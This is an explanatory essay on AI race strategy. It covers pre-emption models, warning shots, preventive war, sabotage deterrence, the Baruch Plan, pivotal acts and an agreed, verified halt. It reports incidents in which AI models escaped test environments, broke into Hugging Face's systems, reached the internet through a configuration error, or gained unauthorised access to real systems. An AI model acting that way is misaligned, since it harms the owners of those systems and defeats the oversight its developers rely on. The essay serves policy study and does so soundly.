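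### Sharing the prize

The second remedy is to give the loser a larger share of the prize. If both get half, neither gains by going first, and Tan's threshold for pre-emption becomes infinite. To match the point at which deployment is worthwhile for both countries, the loser's share has to be at least

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

If the chance of success is 50%, a catastrophe lowers a country's payoff by 100, and deploying lowers it by 1, the required share is 49.5%. This share rises toward half as the catastrophe grows but never exceeds it. A smaller share may be enough for a particular prize. If the prize is 10, leading and following are both worth −48 at a share of 40%, and a country prefers to follow at any higher share.

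Tan suggests a windfall clause, in which developers promise to share any extraordinary profits from AI. But profits are much easier to share than military power. A government that expects half the money but also expects the winner to control its armed forces would be getting less than half the prize. A decisive strategic advantage would also make it very difficult to hold the winner to its promise.

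Tan would combine sharing with inspections, including monitoring of computing hardware and independent audits. Early in a race, inspections could show that the rival was still far from deployment, so the leader could take its time. Near the end, they could instead show a lagging country that the leader was about to deploy, and that country might then rush out an unsafe system of its own. Sharing the prize would make rushing less tempting.

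### Warning shots and the pauses of 2026

Tan expects little from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that some people hope would frighten governments and companies into cooperating. It might convince everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that only raises D, which cancels out. If each side also thinks it is the safer one, the warning makes both hurry. He allows an exception if the disaster is severe enough to bring about liability or prize-sharing.

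Tan's own formula leaves more room for caution than this. Developers may also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they had believed. That would lower π, which does not cancel out of the formula. If π falls from 50% to 25%, the smallest prize that justifies pre-emption doubles, from 2 to 4 when deployment costs 1. A country competing for a prize of 10 would still deploy, but one competing for a prize of 3 would now wait.

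A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped some uses of its frontier models inside its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also worried that Astra, its next model, might be capable of extremely damaging cyberattacks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

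Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had already resumed. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

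Relatively small accidents did slow two leading developers, which counts against a strong version of Tan's claim. OpenAI could not be sure that Anthropic would wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said, only days before the August announcement, that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI reported that its precautions came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

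The September pause also led to repairs. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming on 1 October. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

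But the pauses were short, even compared with the brief leads that recent models have held, and the companies kept competing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by late November OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. A company risks little by pausing training for two weeks if it still has products to sell and expects to catch up.

The accidents also gave the companies private reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI that attacks other people's computers hurts their business. Rivals don't share these losses equally, so the losses don't cancel out, and in Tan's model they work much like a liability. The pauses are therefore better evidence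 against the prediction that warning shots do little than against the algebra behind it.

The pauses are weaker evidence about the situation Tan had in mind, in which a country can deploy a system that decides the outcome of the race and believes its rival is about to do the same. None of the paused models offered that kind of advantage. Governments, the players in Tan's model, also reacted less than the companies did. In September Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

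A longer delay followed in the autumn. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. He said no incident had caused the delay, so it isn't straightforward evidence about warning shots. However, Anthropic had written in August that the July incidents made better security more urgent.

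Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

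Amodei also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would come closer to the exception Tan allows, because each American company would know that its American rivals had to wait too. But it would not have that assurance about Chinese developers.

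## Preventive attack, sabotage and deterrence

A state that fears losing the race can also attack the leader's project before the leader finishes it. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to do so, and losing teams in Intelligence Rising often used force. But fighting causes losses that both sides could avoid by agreeing on terms beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments may fail to agree.

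One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders had a much better idea than Russia's of how well the Japanese army would fight. They couldn't just tell Russia, because Russia would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

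The other reason, the commitment problem, can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. A state that is about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, and its rival would like to accept, but both know that nothing will hold the stronger state to its promise later. The rival may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, and need not expect an invasion.

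### Why a promise of restraint may fail

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. One is stronger today, but the other is about to build AGI. If the stronger state attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning and keeping both prizes, and it loses 0.2 in the war whether or not it wins. Attacking is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 on average.

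If the war costs the rising state 0.2 as well, fighting is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to it. The two prizes together are worth 2, so both states would be better off than in a war under any division that gives the declining state between 1.2 and 1.6, such as all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's. But by tomorrow the rising state will have AGI, and may be able to take everything. The most it can credibly offer is today's whole prize, which is worth 1, so the declining state attacks.

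Now suppose the declining state can count on getting 0.4 of tomorrow's prize. The best peaceful offer rises to 1.4, and a deal exists.

| Change to the example | Fighting is worth | Best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attack |
| The declining state can count on 0.4 tomorrow | 1.2 | 1.4 | Deal |
| War costs the declining state 0.6 instead of 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Deal |
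| Its chance of winning is 55% instead of 70% | 0.9 | 1.0 | Deal |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that, in general, bargaining breaks down in this way if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, peace saves them a total of 0.4. What the rising state can secure by itself goes up from 0.4 today to 1 tomorrow, a shift of 0.6, so bargaining fails. If the declining state can hold on to 0.4 tomorrow, the shift is only 0.2 and peace is possible.

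A plan for a pivotal act can create this problem. If a leader intends to shut down every other AGI project, its rivals have reason to expect little or nothing in the future, at least in the contest over AI. Even if the leader intends to stop there, it can't prove that it won't later use the same power for more, which was Christiano's worry.

A rising state can reassure its rivals better by limiting its future power than by making promises. Fearon notes that such a state can gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let the others make compensating gains. A leader in AI could share its model, put it under joint control or let its rivals stay close behind, but each option would give up some of the power needed for a pivotal act.

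*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts in power this large and rapid usually come from a government's decision to arm. Starting an AGI project is such a decision. The leader in the race may decide not to start one if it knows that its rival will see the project and attack it. The threat of attack can then keep the peace, but only while each side can see what the other is building.

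### How likely is an attack?

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would cause a large enough shift. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a state without AGI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by a private coin toss that no AI could predict, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country if missiles no longer got through.

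In the example, a state with such weapons can count on something tomorrow whatever its rival builds. Fearon concludes that a military advantage from getting to AGI first is too unlikely to justify a preventive strike or an intensive arms race. He also complains that if people may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to acquire such powers wouldn't make much sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

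But Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that the fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied the danger more directly in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later published in a revised version. They considered three scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but thought states were more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same theory by Fearon but finds a significant risk of war before one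 state builds superintelligence.

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it than from a state that is behind. Such an attack would be a pivotal act carried out by military force. Most discussion of preventive attack is about a lagging state that bombs the leader's data centres out of fear. A lagging state has more reason to do this if it expects the leader to attack once it has AGI.

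In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) answered the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He saw a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become helps leaders prepare, but may also persuade one of them to attack. Keeping quiet would mean hoping that the technology somehow brings stability when it arrives.

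Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, recommends a faster and more open race. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. Openness would help with Fearon's first problem by making it harder to bluff. It would help less with the commitment problem, and could make that problem worse if a lagging state could see exactly when its last chance to attack would be. A faster race would also leave less time to negotiate.

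### Turning the threat into deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to keep anyone from seeking dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, the others would sabotage its project, and knowing this would deter each state from trying.

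Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to act against a state building superintelligence, whether that state was going to keep control of it or lose it. Their responses could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, they think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

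"Superintelligence Strategy" denies that it is calling for an attack and contrasts its strategy with a pivotal act. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep any state from finishing the AI system that a pivotal act would need, and a laboratory planning such an act would be an obvious target. Besides this form of deterrence, called MAIM, the strategy includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

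If the threat worked, it could slow everyone down and leave more time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that in a race, slowing the other side helps one's own, but under mutual deterrence each side slows the other and neither gains a lead. The threat could also deter a project that was merely careless, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states might sabotage a rival because they feared its AI would be misaligned.

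### Where the red line would be

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent the use of a nuclear weapon, which is hard to mistake, whereas MAIM has to deter research, which advances gradually. A state might set its red line at the point where AI does AI research without people, because a short lead could grow quickly from there. But this may not begin on any single day. If the line is set too early, states will be sabotaging ordinary commercial development, and if it is set too late, the leader may already be too strong to stop. A leader could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

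Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited action for the start of a larger escalation. This would help after an attack, but the states would still have to agree on what provokes one. Brundage distinguishes a preventive strike from a threat to enforce well-defined safety and security standards. A state that threatened force for breaking an agreed standard would give the other side a clear way to avoid being attacked. Unlike the basic version of MAIM, Brundage's approach requires states to agree on the standards first.

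It's also unclear whom the threats would deter. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it somewhat accurate to model China as a single decision-maker, but many private American companies make their own decisions about AI. China could threaten the American government over a project that the government didn't control or fully understand. IAPS expects the American government to take charge if China began sabotaging its companies, but deterrence is supposed to work before any sabotage begins.

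The first premise IAPS examines is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China's leaders instead see AI mainly as a tool for factories and commerce, they have little reason to threaten anyone over it. In that case, American leaders would be wrong to assume China was deterring them, and Chinese leaders would be wrong to dismiss an American warning as talk about trade.

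### Projects that rivals cannot see or reach

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability requires each side to be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects well enough. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use hundreds of megawatts. But a state might spread a project over many sites, or disguise it as commercial work in a publicly known building. Projects will also be harder to find if they need less and less computing power, as Yudkowsky expects.

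Hendrycks and colleagues suggest more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections. Inspectors would then know more about what was happening inside a known data centre, but they could still miss an undeclared one.

Fearon's example of Japan suggests a further difficulty with threatening sabotage. A state can show that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, and the test doesn't make the next weapon any less destructive. But if it proves that it has access to a rival's computers, it helps the rival fix the weakness, and if it keeps the threat vague, the rival may not believe it.

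MAIM also requires projects to stay vulnerable, but there are good reasons to protect them. Mueller lists three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects: protect them, threaten retaliation, or offer the potential attacker something better than attacking. The first includes hardening, concealing and dispersing a project, all of which weaken MAIM. Security that keeps criminals from stealing a model would also keep out many foreign saboteurs. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar conflict by agreeing to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed exposed to the other. Governments would find it much harder to ask AI companies to leave themselves open to sabotage.

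Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that the situation would be dangerously unstable if states could stop AGI projects only with missiles. This could happen if better monitoring made covert sabotage increasingly impractical and projects also became very resistant to cyberattack. A state might even attack early because it expected to lose the milder options.

### Escalation and false alarms

States might sabotage each other often under MAIM, whereas under mutual assured destruction nobody carries out the threat unless deterrence fails. Any of these acts of sabotage could lead to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities so that a physical attack would kill fewer people, but an attack with few casualties may be more tempting to order. It would still be an attack on another country's territory, and the victim might have nuclear weapons.

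Covert sabotage, one of the milder options, can delay a project, but a developer whose training run fails may not know whether a foreign agency or an ordinary bug caused it. A developer who cannot tell will not learn where the red line is, which makes sabotage less effective as a deterrent. Mueller notes that uncertainty about who was responsible also makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

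A state could also blame the wrong culprit. No government ordered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But if a similar break-in damaged a Chinese laboratory while China and the United States were threatening each other, Beijing might reasonably take it for American sabotage. The agreement between Trump and Xi to share information about AI dangers could help prevent such a mistake if each side believed what the other told it.

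### How much time sabotage buys

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives several precedents from nuclear history, including Allied sabotage of the German programme during the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Such efforts have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more money into a secret weapons programme.

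An AI project may recover from an attack faster than a nuclear one in some ways. Its developers can keep copies of their code and models elsewhere, and the attack doesn't erase what the researchers have learned. But replacing a large data centre full of advanced chips could take much longer, especially if other countries refused to sell the chips.

Whether sabotage is worth the risk depends partly on how long it delays the rival's project. In the two-period example, suppose successful sabotage keeps the states level, so the declining state gets half of tomorrow's prize instead of nothing. An attempt with a 70% chance of success is then worth 0.35. If the project recovers halfway through the second period, the attempt is worth only about half as much, 0.175. A government that expects to lose 0.25 to retaliation would sabotage the project in the first case but not in the second, and a rival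 that knew this would not be deterred in the second case.

Even a short delay could be valuable if states used it to negotiate. But the saboteur may instead use the time to take the lead, which would make it the next target. Repeated sabotage might hold both sides back for years, though each attack would risk escalation.

Other proposals rely less on attack. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling and credits it with starting a necessary debate, but recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, which they present as neither a plan for winning the race nor one for slowing it. Resilience would ease the commitment problem, because a country that could withstand a rival's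 lead would expect to keep more in the future and so have less reason to attack now. But it would also protect that country's own bid for dominance from sabotage.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The best historical precedent for Burdette and Demelash's more likely case is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States could have tried to stop the Soviet Union from building them, and some prominent people thought it should. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would let no country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such countries' capacity to make them. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive war.

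The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues also mention, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and hoped the threat would be enough. He wanted to prevent a future nuclear war that might destroy civilisation, and thought the chance to do so would end when the Soviets had their own bomb. People who favour a pivotal act reason similarly about later AGI projects.

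The American government never adopted such a policy, partly because its monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and few aircraft that could deliver them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have advanced into Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its wartime army home.

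American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the following month. American leaders had political and moral objections to preventive war as well. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later President Truman said, "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war."

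In terms of the two-period example, a decisive victory was doubtful and a war would have brought heavy losses. The United States also expected the second period to have some value, because it would still have its bombs, industry and allies after the Soviet Union caught up. A government that expected to lose everything might have given less weight to its moral objections.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to end the race by agreement. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

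The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and arrange the controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country and halt their own work while the Americans still had bombs, trusting them to disarm later. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have had to give up their monopoly without being able to check whether a secret Soviet programme continued. Both sides faced a commitment problem, which their general distrust of each other made harder to solve.

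Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so he may never have intended to accept a plan that left him without one. The American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 probably made agreement harder. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

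The nuclear precedent offers some reassurance about AGI, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. An open attack on China now would be far more dangerous than one on the Soviet Union in 1946, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and the Soviet Union had none. But a government with AGI might think it could stop its rivals by sabotage, without bombing cities, and so have fewer moral objections to overcome.

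An AGI lead may also grow over time, because AGI could accelerate its owner's research. By contrast, the American lead in atomic weapons shrank as the Soviets worked, since having bombs did not help physicists design new ones much faster. If the AGI lead did grow, a rival that was behind would have more reason to act at once. The leader would have less need to attack, unless it feared theft or feared that a rival would build an unsafe system.

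That last fear has no close counterpart in the 1940s. American leaders worried about what Stalin might do with a bomb, but nobody expected the bomb to escape his control and pursue its own aims. A government that believed this about a rival's AGI could want to stop it even if it trusted the rival completely. It could also offer the rival a reason to stop that doesn't depend on who would win. Baruch could not do this when he asked the Soviet Union to give up a weapon it could expect to control.

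## The case against planning to stop rivals by force, and the alternatives

The Baruch Plan would have ended every country's atomic weapons programme by agreement, including the American one. Most critics of pivotal acts also accept that somebody may have to stop dangerous AGI projects, but they don't want the leading developer to plan on doing it alone. The best-known case against such plans is Andrew Critch's *Pivotal Act Intentions*, from April 2022. Critch reduces the argument he had heard from dozens of people to three steps:

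1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group with a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other projects' hardware, such as drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse charges.

Critch agrees with the first step. He also agrees with the second, except that he would write "the world allows" instead of "the group allows", and his objection to the third follows from that change. Somebody may need to stop the other projects, but it doesn't have to be the group with the AGI, and they don't have to use the AGI to do it. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and they could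 then help bring in regulation.

The argument as Critch states it has a gap, but adding the premise that nobody else will act in time would close it. A commenter under the essay said that defenders of pivotal acts commit no fallacy and are just much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions. Another thought that many of these defenders would admit that a pivotal act will probably fail, and favour it only because they think regulation is even more likely to fail. This commenter suspected that some founders of AI safety underrated governments because of their libertarian background. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about this technology.

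### Harm before anyone acts

Critch also argues that intending to forcibly shut down rival projects does harm even if nobody ever carries out the plan. By "forcibly" he means using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, whether or not they hurt anyone. Examples include hacking, physical sabotage, and flooding the media with AI-written campaigns to get a competitor shut down by legal means.

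An organisation with such a plan has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust their collaborators, who will then stop wanting to work with them. He also expects distrust inside the organisation, because as it grows, its members know each other less well and a newcomer who doubts the plan starts to look like an outsider. In his second essay on the subject, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he warns the chief executive that employees who would violate another company's property for the greater good might do the same to their own company, and leave with its AGI on a thumb drive.

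If the team gets a powerful system, its members will have waited years to make a difference with it. They will also worry that competitors might shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this would make it hard to keep them from acting rashly.

Meanwhile, competitors hear about the plan, for instance from staff who change jobs. They race harder because they want to keep some control over the future and try their own ideas about alignment. They may also fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them.

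Critch offers no data for these predictions. The racing models support him on one point, because making it worse to come second lowers safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues and encourages early deployment in Tan's. The closest example of the distrust he predicts inside an organisation is OpenAI in 2017, when the founders quarrelled over which of them might end up controlling AGI. None of them was planning a pivotal act, so expecting decisive power may be enough to cause such distrust.

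One commenter under the second essay argued that a laboratory's early attitude toward acting alone hardly matters, because once it had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do. The AGI would persuade its owners to act alone if that were a good idea and dissuade them if it were not. Rivals can foresee this, so the laboratory's current opinions shouldn't make them race any harder.

This assumes that the AGI will recommend what is best for everyone, when it may only help its owners get what they want. Even if it does recommend what is best, that might include shutting the rivals down, so the rivals still have something to fear. They also have to choose their pace before the AGI exists, when the laboratory's declared plans are among the few things they can observe.

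### The same weapon in other hands

Critch thinks it matters who plans to build the weapons. Under what he calls Idea A, for "alright", humanity develops ways to destroy computer hardware and keeps them for emergencies, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is building one unsafely. He thinks this would be much better than having to use explosives. Under Idea B, for "bad", AGI developers plan to build these weapons. He rejects Idea B partly because the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers don't understand, and using it for a huge intervention in the world would be a bad way to discover this.

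Several parts of this dispute are factual, including whether governments can be persuaded in time, whether a laboratory can keep its plan secret, and how likely humanity is to survive without a pivotal act. People could in principle settle these questions with evidence, though perhaps too late to be useful.

If a company could destroy its rivals' chips without hurting anyone, and no rival ever suspected the plan, most of Critch's practical objections would disappear. Many people would still object that the company had made a decision for the whole world without asking anyone. A defender could answer that the rivals hadn't asked anyone either before starting projects that might kill everybody. But a real pivotal act would also put people at risk without their consent, and Yudkowsky would accept a substantial chance of killing over a billion people. Better forecasts won't settle how much danger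 a private group may impose on others in order to save them, because that is a question of values.

In the comments under *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Critch contrasts doing as much good as possible by acting alone with respecting other people's boundaries and consent. He had considered writing about the tradeoff between the two, so he seems to think consent is very valuable but doesn't always outweigh the result.

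Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and one reader objected to the word. The reader argued that calling a new COVID test illegitimate blurs together separate complaints, such as that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the wording to "a broader base of consensual actors".

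The new wording is clearer, but it doesn't specify who has to consent. Regulations also bind the companies that lobbied against them, and a treaty to halt AI would be of little use if it applied only to people who wanted to stop. A law differs from a pivotal act in that the people it binds can have a say in making it and some way to challenge or repeal it. A government can also deny people these powers, so moving the decision from a laboratory to a state doesn't automatically make it legitimate.

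### Whether to discourage the idea

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed Critch's interest in other routes, but objected to shunning the concept of a pivotal act and the people who defend it. In a comment on the second essay, he wrote that most people who think such an act is necessary already keep quiet about it. If one turns out to be necessary, he would rather people had spent years examining the options than have a laboratory adopt a poorly thought-out plan at the last minute.

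He also argued that Critch should want open discussion even on his own assumptions. Critch might think a pivotal act is probably unnecessary but still see perhaps a 10% chance that humanity will need one. Stigma around the topic would then slightly improve the odds if no pivotal act is needed, but make survival much harder if one is.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on how likely humanity is to need a pivotal act, and on how much stigma changes the chance of survival in each case. Suppose stigma raises the chance of survival by two percentage points when no pivotal act is necessary, because laboratories trust each other more. If there is a 90% chance that none is necessary, the average gain is 1.8 points, and stigma would have to lower the chance of survival by more than 18 points in the other 10% of cases to do more harm than good. If the chance that humanity needs a pivotal act is 50%,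 a loss of just over two points is enough. Bensinger puts most of his hope in such an act, so stigma looks much worse to him than it does to Critch.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, answered that the concept itself narrows the search, because it leads people to look for single, powerful acts and exclude, for example, a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year. Arbital's definition does deliberately exclude small improvements. He also thought that on LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, the stigma was instead attached to gentler proposals, which people dismissed as unworkable.

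Bensinger proposed a truce in which he would publicly encourage people to consider pivotal processes, though he gave them only a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if Critch, Kulveit and others did the same for pivotal acts. This would have addressed the complaint about stigma, but not Critch's worry that open support for pivotal acts frightens rivals.

### Pivotal processes

Critch's alternative, from June 2022, is the "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions together bring about a change large enough to make humanity safe. His example is the internet "immune system", with its pulse emitters for disabling rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He doesn't predict that such a process will succeed, but he thinks it would be safer because the world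 would change one piece at a time, and easier because nobody would alarm others by trying to transform the world alone.

Besides asking who would run the emitters, Yudkowsky asked whether Critch's phrase "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software to withstand even flaws in the chips. He also asked whether drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and whether the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. Another commenter suggested, as a possible reading, that every practical route to safety includes steps outside the Overton window. Yudkowsky didn't say this in the exchange, though he had said the same of every pivotal act he knew of.

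Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work, but commenters gave good reasons to doubt it. One, who worked on secure hardware and software, explained that engineers can make a computer very hard to hack if it runs fixed code and accepts only a few kinds of message. But a machine that looks for rogue AI has to read whatever a suspected AI sends. Another commenter pointed out that a crude detector will either shut down computers everywhere or miss the rogue AI, while a precise one probably needs constant updates, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

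False alarms alone could make the system unusable. If it checked 100 million computers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise 100 false alarms every day. The hardware specialist thought a non-nuclear pulse device would probably still need an explosive charge, so responding to a false alarm might mean firing a missile into another country.

These objections show that Critch picked a poor example, but other processes might work better. Bensinger objects more generally that extra steps and actors add points of failure. If a plan needs ten countries, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing its part, the plan has only about a 35% chance of working. But extra actors can add protection. If three independent safeguards each stop 70% of dangerous projects, fewer than 3% get past all three. The reliability of a process therefore depends on whether its participants can cover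 for each other or are all indispensable.

Another commenter thought the debate should be about specific proposals. They said it was clear how a world without AI hardware would be safe and how an AGI could bring that about, but nobody had described a process in similar detail.

### An agreed and verified halt

MIRI itself has since done much of that work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published in May 2025 by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team, proposes that countries build an "Off Switch" for AI, meaning the technology, laws and institutions that governments need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Building it would not commit anyone to using it, but the team wants governments to use it eventually, in a worldwide "Halt" that might last for decades, until researchers have good reason to believe that further progress won't cause a catastrophe.

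A Halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developers. This stage is close to what Critch wanted from Idea A. They would then impose a pause lasting months or years, and use that time to set up a long moratorium. Safe uses of AI, for example in medicine, could continue, and a closely supervised international project might one day develop more advanced systems.

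The team compares this with three other courses and rates the danger of each:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

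The ratings are the team's judgements, and the low ones assume that the Halt works. If only careful countries observed it, the risk of losing control could remain as high as before.

Unlike a pivotal act, an agreed halt also stops the leader. Nobody has to fear what the winner will do, because nobody wins while it lasts. But each country has to know that the others have really stopped, and that requires several kinds of verification:

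- Inspectors need to know where the specialised AI chips are and whether any are missing. This is feasible at present because large AI projects need many chips and few companies can make them.
- They also need to know what the chips are doing, ideally without reading the owner's data. Possible methods include measuring power use, limiting the connections between chips and building monitoring devices into the chips themselves.
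- Someone has to watch for secret chip factories and data centres, and estimate the "breakout time", meaning how long a country that cheated would need to build a dangerous system.
- If the routine checks turn up something suspicious, inspectors need more intrusive ones, such as site visits and a look through the computer logs.

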